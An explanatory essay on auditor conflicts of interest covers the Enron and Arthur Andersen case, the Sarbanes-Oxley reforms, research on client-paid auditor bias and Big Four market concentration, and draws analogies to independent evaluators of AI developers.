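# Conflicts of interest in financial auditing and what they warn about AI audits

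## Why do companies choose and pay their own auditors, and what went wrong at Enron?

In a financial audit, accountants from outside a company examine its accounts. In the United States, every company listed on a stock exchange must publish accounts each year, and an audit firm must attach its opinion on whether they "are free of material misstatement, whether caused by error or fraud". A misstatement is material if it is large enough to matter to an investor's decision. The opinion offers reasonable assurance, which is less than a guarantee. According to *Auditor Independence*, an article in the Southern California Law Review, auditors inspect records, confirm balances with third parties and test transactions in detail. They often also test internal controls, the procedures a company uses to guard against error and fraud in its accounts.

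Most people who rely on an auditor's opinion are outsiders, such as shareholders, lenders and pension funds, who cannot inspect the company's books themselves. But the company chooses and pays the auditor. Under this client-pays model, the auditor's customer has different interests from the people the audit is meant to serve. Investors want bad news early, while the managers who prepared the accounts may want to delay or understate it, and their company can dismiss the auditor. An auditor who gives in to them seldom has to lie outright, because accounts involve many judgements, such as what a rarely traded contract is worth or whether a partnership's debts belong on the company's own balance sheet.

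The traditional defence of letting companies choose and pay their own auditors is that auditors need to protect their reputations. A company buys an audit because investors trust the auditor's name. On this view, no single fee is worth helping a client commit fraud, because the auditor would risk losing all its other clients. The argument is reasonable, but Enron is the case people most often cite against it.

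Accountants call an auditor independent in fact if the auditor is actually free from influence, and independent in appearance if an informed outsider would believe so. An auditor can have either kind of independence without the other, since one with a large fee at stake may still judge honestly and one with no visible tie to the client may be looking for a job there. The US Supreme Court has asked for both, describing the auditor as a "public watchdog" who must "maintain total independence from the client at all times". Since nobody can observe an auditor's state of mind, the rules mostly govern fees, other services and job moves, which outsiders can see.

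### How US law came to require audits

Congress made audits compulsory after the stock market crash of 1929. The Securities Act of 1933 required them for companies selling new securities to the public. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and extended the requirement to the regular reports of companies whose securities already traded. Congress gave the work to private accounting firms rather than government auditors. Many companies were already hiring these firms voluntarily, and Congress let companies keep choosing and paying their own auditors.

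Arthur Carter, an accountant, argued for that outcome at a Senate hearing in 1933. *Accounting's Big Lie*, a long critique of the client-pays model by the Project On Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group, recounts the exchange. "Who audits you?" a senator asked. "Our conscience," Carter replied. Asked how an auditor differed from a company's own controller, its head of accounting, Carter answered that the controller "is in the employ of the company". That is true, but the company also pays the auditor, so the distinction is smaller than it sounds. The law had guaranteed demand for audits and let each company choose its own auditor. For nearly seventy years, there was no public body whose main job was to inspect the auditors.

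### Andersen and Enron

Enron began as a natural gas pipeline operator and turned itself into an energy trading conglomerate during the 1990s. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. For 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and about $27 million for non-audit services, meaning consulting, tax and other work that an audit firm sells to a company. It expected the total to reach about $100 million a year. (The Fifth Circuit's *United States v. Arthur Andersen LLP* (2004), a federal appeals court opinion that gives one of the fullest accounts of the affair, puts the revenue for 2000 at $58 million.)

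The two organisations were close in other ways. More than 100 Andersen people worked on the account, many of them exclusively in Enron's Houston offices. Andersen also carried out internal audit work for Enron, so it was helping to run checks that an outside auditor would normally want to assess for itself. Enron's chief accounting officer, its treasurer and dozens of others had come from Andersen. This kind of movement between auditor and client is known as the revolving door.

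Andersen had given in to Enron well before the final crisis. The Project On Government Oversight reports that when Andersen audited Enron's 1997 accounts, it found $51 million of problems and proposed corrections that would have cut Enron's income for the year from $105 million to $54 million. Andersen approved the accounts even though Enron declined to make the corrections.

The later trouble centred on special purpose entities, separate companies that Enron used to do business without showing the results on its own balance sheet. Four of these, known as the Raptors, held mostly Enron stock as their capital and traded with LJM, a partnership run by Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow. A memo dated 6 February 2001, which Andersen later confirmed as genuine, describes a meeting of the firm's executives on whether to keep Enron as a client. They discussed the transactions that Enron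 kept off its balance sheet and Fastow's conflict of interest, but Andersen kept Enron as a client.

By then Enron's share price was falling and some of the Raptors were making sharp losses. Enron wanted to combine the four so that the profitable ones would hide the others' losses. Andersen's experts in Chicago told David Duncan, the partner who led the Enron team, that this would be a "black and white" violation of accounting rules. According to the Fifth Circuit, the Houston team ignored the advice, and Enron's published results for the first quarter of 2001 hid the losses. The jury at Andersen's later trial also heard that the firm had taken at least one accountant off Enron work, at Enron's request, after Enron disagreed with his advice. The accountant usually named is Carl Bass, a member of the Andersen group that ruled on difficult accounting questions.

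On 16 October 2001 Enron announced a $1.01 billion charge against earnings and a $1.2 billion reduction in shareholders' equity to correct an accounting error. Andersen had told Enron that it was misleading to call the charge "non-recurring", as the draft announcement did, but Enron kept the phrase. Nancy Temple, an Andersen lawyer, then suggested deleting from the firm's emails the record that Andersen had thought it misleading.

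The shredding happened in the same weeks. On 10 October a Houston partner, Michael Odom, urged staff to follow the firm's document policy, adding that if they destroyed papers in the normal course and a lawsuit was filed the next day, "that's great". Two days later Temple logged the Enron matter internally as a "government regulatory investigation" and asked Odom whether the team was complying with the policy. On 19 October Andersen received a copy of an SEC letter disclosing an informal inquiry into Enron. On 23 October Duncan called an urgent, compulsory meeting and told the team to comply with the policy. The waste paper leaving the Houston office had stayed fairly steady all year, at under 500 pounds a load, but on 25 October it came to just under 2,500 pounds. Shredding stopped only after the SEC served Andersen with a subpoena on 8 November.

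Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. At a House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing the following month, Representative James Greenwood put the losses at more than 4,000 jobs and $70 billion in wealth. Prosecutors charged Andersen with obstructing the SEC's investigation, Duncan pleaded guilty to the same offence, and a jury convicted the firm on 15 June 2002. Andersen maintained that its Houston staff had been tidying their files before a visit from Chicago supervisors, and that it had preserved many documents.

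In May 2005 the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005) because the trial judge had misdescribed the crime to the jury. The instructions allowed a guilty verdict even if Andersen "honestly and sincerely believed its conduct was lawful", according to the ruling as quoted in the law firm Cooley's *Never Too Late?*. The Court left open whether Andersen had acted with criminal intent, as The New York Times reported at the time, so *Auditor Independence* goes too far in saying that the decision "exonerated" the firm. In December 2005 the Fifth Circuit's *United States v. Andersen, LLP* (2005) sent the case back so that the government could move to drop it, and no second jury ever considered Andersen's intent. By the time of the Supreme Court's ruling, Andersen had shrunk from 28,000 US employees to about 200, and its former clients had moved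 to rival firms.

### Did the fees cause the failure?

The fees, the overruled advice, the staff who moved between Andersen and Enron, and the destruction of papers are all documented. According to CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002), a special committee of Enron's board concluded in February 2002 that Andersen "did not fulfill its professional responsibilities" in its audits. The committee had its own reasons to spread the blame. Andersen (2002) made this point in its reply, calling the report a "self-review", and blamed the collapse on poor business decisions by Enron's executives and board. Andersen had a point about the collapse, since auditors did not make Enron's investments. An honest audit would have revealed the losses sooner but would not have prevented them.

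The claim that the fees caused the bad audits is an inference. None of this evidence shows an Andersen partner approving a piece of accounting to protect revenue, and the criminal case concerned documents, so the courts did not need to rule on conflicts of interest. Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, argued in January 2002 that the money could not have mattered much, since Enron supplied a fraction of one per cent of the revenue of a $10 billion organisation. Enron's $52 million was indeed only about half of one per cent, but that share doesn't measure how much Enron mattered to Duncan, who ran the audit. His career "essentially hung on the success of Enron", according to Robert Prentice, a business professor quoted by the Project On Government Oversight. The argument from reputation also fails here, because the person making the judgement bore only a small part of the risk to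 the firm's name.

The Raptors are the best evidence for the inference. Andersen's own experts saw the problem and gave a clear answer, but the team closest to Enron went against it. Difficult accounting and concealment by the client, which often cause auditors to miss a misstatement, therefore don't explain this failure. Some pressure to please Enron is by far the most likely explanation. The audit fee, the consulting fee, the hope of a job at Enron and plain familiarity all pushed in the same direction, so their effects cannot be separated in this one case. Researchers have tried to separate them by comparing many audits.

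### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after a second accounting scandal, at the telecommunications company WorldCom, revived a stalled reform effort. The Act bans audit firms from selling certain non-audit services to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping, the design of financial information systems and the internal audit work that Andersen had done for Enron. It also transfers the hiring of the auditor from managers to the audit committee, a group of board members who are not managers at the company. That committee must approve in advance any other service the auditor provides.

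Two of the rules apply to individuals. The partner leading an audit must hand it over after five years. A firm may not audit a company if the company's chief executive or a senior finance officer worked for the firm on its audit within the past year. The second rule creates a cooling-off period, a required wait before someone may move between an auditor and an organisation it audits.

Had these rules applied to Enron, the ban would have removed a good part of the $27 million, but the $25 million audit fee would have stayed. The ban still permits most tax work and some other services, and *Auditor Independence* cites a count in which non-audit work made up 18% of what US public companies paid their auditors in 2021. Duncan led the Enron team for five years, from 1997 through 2001, so the rotation rule would have let him serve the whole term. Enron's chief accounting officer and treasurer held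 their posts throughout that period, and a one-year wait would have ended long before the Raptors. Enron also already had an audit committee.

Moore and Bazerman (2012) write in *How can we prevent another Enron, or worse?* that the draft Act required companies to change audit firms periodically, but that heavy lobbying by the accounting industry weakened this to a change of lead partner. Companies objected, then and later, that a new firm must learn their systems from scratch, which costs money. One company that made this argument to regulators had kept the same auditor for 129 years.

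The Act's largest change was to create a public inspector, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). This nonprofit corporation writes auditing standards, inspects audit firms and can punish them. The SEC appoints its members and must approve its standards and budget. Public companies and broker-dealers fund it through a levy. A company can't lower its levy by complaining about a strict inspection, and audit firms can't choose their inspector. The PCAOB therefore operates outside the client-pays model, but the audit market it oversees still uses that model. Companies pay their own auditors as they did in 2001, although a committee of each company's directors now chooses the auditor.

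### The PCAOB in late 2026

The PCAOB inspects audit firms and does not depend on clients as they do, but it still depends on the SEC and Congress. In 2025 Congress considered merging the board into the SEC, but dropped the provision before passing that year's budget act. In January 2026 the SEC cut the board's budget by 9.4% to $362 million, its levy by 18.4% to $306 million and its chair's pay by 52%, CFO Dive reported. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, called the board's mission crucial and said regulators must avoid burdening businesses excessively. Francine McKenna, who teaches accounting and writes about the industry, predicted that enforcement would suffer.

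Regulators continued to loosen oversight. In August the board planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). In September it eased its standard for how audit firms control the quality of their own work (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*). The proposal behind that change would have freed the largest firms from having an outside expert evaluate those controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). The SEC, meanwhile, was planning to relax some of the audit rules that date from Enron. Audit firms stood to lose more than $400 million in fees and were trying to protect them (Umesh, 2026, *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk*), so in this case they had a financial interest in keeping the rules.

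The board remains active. In November it created five specialist enforcement units, which *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct* (Prickett, 2026) describes as a way to strengthen its investigations. The same month it adopted a plan for 2026 to 2030 and a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs the SEC's approval. Under the plan, enforcement will concentrate on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). That may be a sensible use of less money, but it gives lower priority to weak audits of companies that have not yet failed, because the damage can't yet be demonstrated. Andersen's audits of Enron looked like that until the autumn of 2001.

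### Terms for AI

Much of this vocabulary also applies to artificial intelligence. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. AI evaluators are outside organisations that test those models or examine a developer's safety practices. An evaluator is an auditor when it checks those models or practices against a stated standard, as an accounting firm checks accounts against accounting rules. Embedded evaluators have staff who work inside a developer, with almost as much access as an employee. Independence in fact and in appearance means the same for AI evaluators as for accountants. So does auditor capture, which is when an auditor's judgements serve the organisation under audit instead of the people who rely on the result. Andersen's team in Houston was also embedded, so it saw Enron's books up close and had daily contact with the people who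 wanted them approved.

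## Does being paid by the client bias an auditor's findings?

In 1981 the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo defined the quality of an audit as the chance that the auditor will discover a fault in a client's accounts and report it. An auditor who detects 80% of faults and reports 90% of those tells investors about 72% of all faults. If the same auditor reports only half of the faults detected, the figure drops to 40%. Detection depends mostly on skill and effort, and reporting depends mostly on independence, although an auditor who would rather not find faults can also look less hard.

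DeAngelo expected large audit firms to be less biased by client fees, because a firm with many other clients has more to lose if its reputation suffers.

### The reputation argument in numbers

Andersen's fees allow a rough check. Suppose an auditor that refuses a client's demand will certainly lose that client, while giving in carries some chance of a scandal that destroys the firm. A firm that cared only about revenue would give in only if the chance of scandal was smaller than the client's share of its revenue. The $52 million that Enron paid was 0.56% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9.3 billion, so on these assumptions Andersen should have refused unless it put the chance of scandal below about one in 180.

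By the same arithmetic, David Duncan, whose career depended on Enron, was better off giving in unless ruin was almost certain. The calculation is crude because it leaves out conscience, the risk of prison and the chance that the client backs down, but it shows how far a partner's interests can differ from the firm's. A firm can correct for this by letting people with no stake in the client overrule the partner, which Andersen failed to do over the Raptors.

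### Bias without intent

All of this assumes that the auditor knows the right answer and decides whether to report it. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) argued that the real problem is unconscious bias rather than fraud. Accounts leave a lot to judgement, and an honest auditor with close ties to a client may interpret ambiguous evidence in the client's favour. In DeAngelo's terms, such an auditor fails to discover the fault rather than choosing not to report it.

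If they are right, some of the usual remedies are weak. Threats of punishment work only on people who know they are doing wrong. According to Martin, an accounting professor who summarised the article, disclosing a conflict might make the auditor's bias worse.

The most direct evidence comes from *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010), which tested 139 auditors at one of the Big Four, the largest accounting networks (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). All of them had recently arrived from Andersen, after its conviction. Each auditor considered five hard accounting problems that the rules did not settle. Half read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the others read that they were working for an outside investor considering putting money into it. The first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time and the second group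 21%. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 4% of the time. The auditors working for the company also gave valuations more favourable to it, but chance could more easily explain that difference.

A few words on a questionnaire produced this gap, with no real client involved. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", which must have put participants on their guard. A real client should exert a stronger pull, but real auditors can also be sued, unlike those in the experiment. There was no neutral group, so we can't tell whether the company's auditors were too lenient or the investor's too strict. This is also only one experiment, although it seems to have been published twice, since Accounting Today's *Paper's findings not new to profession* describes the 2002 article as resting on 139 auditors and five problems.

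Moore and colleagues then ran two experiments with people who were not auditors, to find out what in the relationship caused the bias. Each experiment put 112 people in groups of four, with a buyer and a seller of a company and an adviser to each. After advising their clients, the advisers privately estimated the company's value. They earned extra money if their estimate was close to that of a panel of accounting and finance professors, which was $14 million. In the first of these experiments, the sellers' advisers gave an average estimate of $17.6 million and the buyers' advisers $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their average was $4.2 million below the panel's estimate.

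Some advisers received a flat fee, some a share of their client's gains, and some the prospect of more business. These terms made no significant difference to the private estimates. If the same is true of auditors, the form of the fee matters less than whom they feel they are working for, and a reform that changed only the payment would be less likely to reduce bias. But the experiment had only 56 advisers across six conditions, about nine in each, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of money.

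However, King found in *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game* (2002) that the bias went away when the people playing auditors belonged to groups that pressed them to conform to group goals. An audit firm with strong professional standards may be such a group, but so may a team that has spent years in one client's offices, and that team's goals might be the client's.

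### The Gujarat experiment

The players in these laboratory studies had only a few dollars at stake. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues joined with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, in western India, to change the terms on which real auditors worked.

Since 1996 Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants and report to the regulator. The safeguards were good on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit a plant for more than three years running, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But doing the work properly at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees, and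 plants paid an average of about 24,000 (roughly $480) for an audit, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years the researchers put a randomly chosen half of them under a new system with four parts:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
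- They had engineering colleges re-check a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year they tied pay to accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

The other plants stayed with the old system. Their auditors reported 7% of them as over the limit for airborne particles, but re-checks found that about 59% were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, in a band that held only 19% of the re-check readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant as complying.

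Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report compliance falsely. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come from finding better auditors. Plants under the new system also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in water and mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limits hardly rose. A few plants with extreme readings account for part of the average reduction, and capping those readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

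This is the best evidence that auditors' incentives can change what they report, but it does not isolate the effect of being paid by the client. The experiment introduced random assignment, pooled pay and re-checks together, then added accuracy bonuses a year later, and its sample was too small to test each part separately. Duflo and colleagues doubt that some of the parts would work alone. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, they would look for lenient ones regardless of who paid. Reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began, which suggests that they helped, but there was no randomised comparison of auditors with and without bonuses.

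The experiment also dealt with an easier problem than the one in company accounts. Much of the false reporting in Gujarat consisted of made-up readings, which one would expect better incentives to stop, so the result is weak evidence about bias that auditors don't notice in themselves. An engineer can also check a reading by measuring the same chimney again ten days later, but no one can check the value of a rarely traded contract that way.

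### Who pays for credit ratings?

A change in who paid for bond ratings comes closer to testing the effect of payment alone. Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, and investors once paid for the grades. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead, and its rival S&P did the same in July 1974. Between those changes, the two agencies rated the same bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

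*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of bonds issued from 1971 to 1978. Before S&P began charging issuers, Moody's rated the same bond higher on average. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, worth roughly a tenth of a percentage point on the interest rate, or $51,000 a year to the issuer in 1974. Ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating or probably paid higher fees.

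But higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) argues that companies tell an agency more when they have a contract with it. After the change, ratings from agencies that charged issuers became more accurate and timely predictors of default, compared with ratings that investors paid for, and the more optimistic ones predicted higher profits. This would mean S&P raised its ratings partly because it had learned good news. The two findings are compatible, since an agency could learn more from its clients and also rate them too favorably.

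Newer evidence strengthens the case that credit rating agencies inflate ratings for the clients who pay them. In *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, Herpfer and Maturana (2025) studied loans whose interest rate rises automatically if an agency downgrades the borrower. The borrower pays the agency, so a downgrade costs the agency's own client money, at a median of $520,000 a year. The more a downgrade would cost, the less often it happened. A one standard deviation increase in the cost was associated with a 26% fall in the chance of a downgrade in a given quarter. The pattern held within individual loans over time, so it does not just reflect differences between borrowers. Private good news about the borrowers is unlikely to explain it, because among companies with the same rating, those with costlier downgrades were closer to default on a standard measure.

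The same study casts doubt on the argument that concern for reputation prevents bias. S&P and Moody's both settled with the US government over mortgage-security ratings inflated before the 2008 financial crisis, and both renewed their commitment to rating quality. Yet their reluctance to downgrade paying clients stayed about the same from 2001 to 2016.

Having investors pay instead may not remove the conflict of interest, because an investor who already owns a company's bonds also prefers a particular rating. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives preliminary evidence that investors' preferences can bias the ratings they pay for. Scrutiny by sophisticated investors reduced the effect.

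### Consulting fees

Most researchers who study company audits have examined a narrower question, whether providing non-audit services makes an auditor more lenient. They can't observe an auditor giving in to a client, so they rely on indirect signs, and their findings have varied with the sign they chose.

Large discretionary accruals may mean that managers are manipulating reported profits. These accruals are the part of a company's profit that comes from accounting adjustments rather than cash and that a statistical model of its business can't explain. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management*, found larger discretionary accruals at companies that paid their auditors more for non-audit work. Those companies were also more likely to report small earnings surprises, another common sign of manipulation. Companies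 that paid more for the audit itself showed the opposite pattern.

DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, looked at going-concern opinions, in which an auditor warns that a company may not survive. They found no link between these warnings and fees of any kind, and concluded that fear of lawsuits and lost reputation mattered more to auditors than the fees.

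These two results may not conflict. If a company collapses soon after a clean opinion, everyone can see that the auditor gave no warning, but a generous estimate in the accounts of a healthy company will probably never come to light. An auditor's concern for its reputation should therefore protect investors better in the first case than in the second.

A third group of researchers used restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. *Auditor Independence, Non‐Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) compared companies that restated with similar ones that did not, using detailed fee data for 1995 to 2000. It found no significant link between restatements and fees for financial information systems or internal audit, two of the services that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had banned. Companies that bought tax services from their auditors restated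 less often, perhaps because the auditors learned something useful from the tax work. Higher fees for unspecified services were associated with more restatements.

The fees an auditor hopes to earn may influence it more than the fees it already earns. Causholli, Chambers and Payne, in *Future nonaudit service fees and audit quality* (2014), examined clients that bought little non-audit work one year and much more the next. Before Sarbanes-Oxley, these clients showed more signs of managing their earnings in the year before their purchases grew, especially if they had strong reasons to do so. Andersen similarly expected its annual fees at Enron to almost double. Measuring only current fees would miss this pressure.

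Selection makes all these figures hard to interpret. Companies decide how much consulting to buy, and their reasons also affect their accounts. A company buying a competitor, for example, needs more advice and has more estimates in its books, so its fees and accruals will rise together even if the fees don't influence its auditor. Selection can also bias the figures the other way, because a company with something to hide may buy no consulting in order to look clean, and an auditor may turn down extra work from a client it distrusts. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they can measure. Going-concern opinions and accruals are also crude measures of bias, and *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* raises the possibility that studies find no effect because these measures are too weak to reveal a real one.

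*Audit Firm Tenure, Non‐Audit Services, and Internal Assessments of Audit Quality* (Bell, Causholli and Knechel, 2015) measured audit quality more directly, using internal ratings of each audit. It found no overall link between quality and non-audit fees, but higher fees were associated with better audits at SEC-registered companies and worse audits at private companies.

Together, these studies are decent evidence that consulting fees don't have a large effect at every client. They can't rule out damage at a few clients, and a few like Enron are enough to do great harm. They also can't show whether being paid by the client biases auditors, because every company in them chose and paid its own auditor.

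### Job moves and long relationships

The early studies of the revolving door agree more closely. *Former audit partners and abnormal accruals* (Menon and Williams, 2004) found that companies with a former partner of their audit firm as an officer or director had larger unexplained accruals in 1998 and 1999. *Audit quality and executive officers' affiliations with CPA firms* (Lennox, 2005) found that companies whose executives had worked for the audit firm were more likely to receive clean opinions. In 71% of these cases an auditor had gone to work for a client, and in the rest the executive's new company had hired his or her old firm.

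Selection is a problem here too. A company with complicated accounts has good reason to hire someone who already understands them, and complicated accounts tend to contain more estimates. A former auditor may also keep better books and so deserve a clean opinion. A comparison by Geiger (2002), sent to the SEC while it was writing the Sarbanes-Oxley rules, partly addresses the first objection. Companies that hired finance staff from their current auditor had higher discretionary accruals than companies that hired from other accounting firms or from elsewhere. The tie to the current auditor therefore seems to matter, not just a background in auditing.

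The effect of a former audit partner joining a client may depend on the job they take. CFO Dive reported on a study of 4,906 companies in the nine years from 2004, about 6% of which had a former partner of their audit firm on the audit committee. The researchers considered these partners' inside knowledge an advantage. A committee member oversees the audit, whereas a finance chief prepares the accounts being audited and has more to gain from a lenient audit.

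Auditors can also become familiar with a client without anyone changing jobs. Short, Toffel and Hugill, in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), studied nearly 17,000 audits of supplier factories and found that individual auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had audited before, and also when the factory paid for the audit. Bell and colleagues measured how long the audit firm had stayed instead. They found that first-year audits were the weakest and that at SEC-registered companies quality was highest when the firm had a very long tenure. Both findings can be true, because a firm can keep what it has learned about a client while changing the people it sends. This is the argument for rotating partners instead of firms.

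Rotation rules have not produced a clean test of that idea. Australia requires partners to hand over an audit after five years. *Do Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure Influence Accruals Quality* (2025) covers 25,756 annual audits there from 2004 to 2023, but only 17% of them followed a compulsory change of partner. In 55%, the partner had changed voluntarily before the limit, for reasons that may also have affected the accounts.

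## Why do four firms audit most large companies, and could AI auditing go the same way?

A company can replace an auditor that has grown too close to it only if another firm can do the work. In the 1980s eight accounting firms could audit a large multinational, but by 2002 only four could.

### From eight firms to four

In June 1989 Ernst & Whinney merged with Arthur Young to form what is now EY. Two months later Deloitte Haskins & Sells merged with Touche Ross to form what is now Deloitte. Andersen and Price Waterhouse also planned a merger that year but called it off. EY and KPMG proposed a merger in 1997, then withdrew the proposal. In 1998 Price Waterhouse merged with Coopers & Lybrand to form PwC, reducing the number of large firms to five. There were still five until 2002, when prosecutors indicted Andersen over the Enron documents and its clients and staff left.

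Congress asked its investigative agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to study the effects of the mergers. In GAO's *Public Accounting Firms* (2003), partners at the merged firms said they had combined partly because their clients were expanding abroad and wanted auditors with offices in the same countries. The firms also wanted more specialists, bigger consulting businesses and more capital to spend on computers and training. Some merged mainly to keep up with rivals that had already merged.

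The study gives these US market shares for the four largest firms of each year:

| Year | Share of public companies, by sales | Share of public companies, by number |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 63% | 51% |
| 1997 | 71% | 65% |
| 2002 | 99% | 78% |

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of each firm's percentage market share. Eight equal firms would score 1,250 and four would score 2,500. After Andersen's exit, the audit market scored 2,566, above the 1,800 threshold that US authorities then used to define a highly concentrated market.

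The market for small companies' audits is much less concentrated. According to GAO's *Audits of Public Companies* (2008), the Big Four audited 98% of US public companies with revenue above $1 billion in both 2002 and 2006. Over the same period, their share of companies with revenue below $100 million fell from 44% to 22%. The concentration index for those small companies fell to about 800, low enough to count as unconcentrated.

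Recent British figures show the same split. In 2024 the Big Four earned 98% of the audit fees paid by the FTSE 350, the largest companies on the London Stock Exchange, according to *Audit market and competition developments 2025 Update* (2025) by the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates UK auditors. Smaller firms did 13% of FTSE 350 audits, up from 6% in 2020. In the wider group of listed companies, banks and insurers, they did 40% of the audits but earned only about 9% of the fees. The Big Four have been deliberately leaving London's junior stock market to mid-sized firms, as Ward-Brennan (2026) reported in *Big Four's AIM exodus accelerates as mid-tier firms seize mandates*. Smaller firms are therefore growing partly by taking clients the Big Four no longer want.

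### Why other firms stay out

The four firms are much larger than their competitors. In 2002 KPMG, the smallest of the four in the United States, had US revenue of $3.2 billion, while Grant Thornton, the fifth-largest firm, had $400 million. GAO simulated mergers among the smaller firms and found that the combined firms would still lack the resources to compete for large clients. Smaller firms also have trouble raising money to grow, because most accounting firms are partnerships and depend on their partners for capital.

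Companies also want an auditor that investors recognise and that knows their industry. In GAO's 2003 survey, 88% of the large companies that answered said they would not consider a firm outside the Big Four. GAO also traced 1,085 former Andersen clients that changed auditors between October 2001 and December 2002, and only one with assets above $5 billion went to a smaller firm. This preference reinforces itself because a firm can hardly gain experience of very large audits until a very large company hires it.

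Many smaller firms don't want to audit large companies. They told GAO that the risk of lawsuits and the cost of insurance made this work less attractive than other ways to grow. By 2008, more than 70% of them were not trying to win large public clients. Grant Thornton retreated from large UK audits after regulators fined it for shortcomings. In July 2026 it was trying to return, according to The Irish Times' *Grant Thornton seeks tougher UK regulation* (2026).

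### What concentration costs

A company that needs a Big Four auditor may have far fewer than four choices. GAO gives the example of an oil company that wants to replace its auditor. A second Big Four firm already does its internal audit work, so independence rules exclude it. A third specialises in small oil companies and doesn't bid. That leaves one candidate, which probably knows it has no competitor. In a market this small, conflict-of-interest rules therefore limit a company's choice of auditor. When the Sarbanes-Oxley Act stopped auditors from selling certain services to the companies they audit, some of those sales moved to the other large firms, which then could not become the auditor without giving them up.

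It is less clear how often this matters. In GAO's 2008 survey, 96% of large companies bought some non-audit services from a Big Four firm, but only 9% of those that had kept their auditor since 2003 called the independence rules a major reason for staying. Some companies avoid giving one of the four any work that would disqualify it as their auditor, so that they can switch to it if needed.

A more serious harm is that authorities become reluctant to punish a large firm severely. In August 2005, three months after the Supreme Court overturned Andersen's conviction, KPMG admitted selling fraudulent tax shelters that had helped wealthy clients evade at least $2.5 billion in tax. Prosecutors charged the firm with conspiracy but agreed to defer the case. In return, KPMG paid $456 million, accepted limits on its tax business and worked under an outside monitor. Prosecutors later dropped the charge.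 The Attorney General, Alberto Gonzales, said that convicting an organisation can hurt innocent workers and even the national economy. A conviction could well have left three firms to audit almost every large company. A firm that knows this has less reason to fear the law, which weakens one of the main checks on biased audits.

The evidence that concentration raises prices is weaker. In 2003 GAO built a model in which companies chose auditors on price alone, and it gave the Big Four 64% of the companies in the sample, close to their actual 62%. Economies of scale could therefore produce a market like this even if the firms competed hard. Between 2000 and 2006, audit fees almost tripled relative to assets at companies with revenue above $1 billion. But GAO used statistical analysis to attribute the rise to factors other than concentration, and auditors and companies mostly pointed to the extra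 work that Sarbanes-Oxley required.

The economists Joseph Gerakos and Chad Syverson estimated in 2015 that losing any one of the Big Four would cost US public companies more than $1 billion a year, because many would have to use an auditor they liked less. They estimated that requiring companies to change auditors periodically would cost even more.

It is also unclear whether concentration makes audits worse. In 2003, GAO found no research linking changes in audit quality to the mergers, and many of the people it consulted for its 2008 report thought audits had improved. The FRC reports that UK audits have improved since 2018 and that the largest firms' audits are better than those of smaller firms. In theory, concentration could lower quality because an auditor with few rivals has less reason to work hard for its clients, or raise it because a company that wants a lenient auditor has fewer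 firms to choose from.

### Attempts to open the market

Since 2016 EU law has required listed companies, banks and insurers to change their audit firm after ten years, although countries may allow longer if the company invites competing bids. The law also caps an auditor's non-audit fees from a client at 70% of the average audit fee the client paid over the previous three years. Britain kept similar rules when it left the EU. These rules limit how familiar auditors become with their clients and how much they earn from consulting, but they don't create new competitors. In 2024, 29 FTSE 350 companies changed their auditor, and every one moved from one Big Four firm to another.

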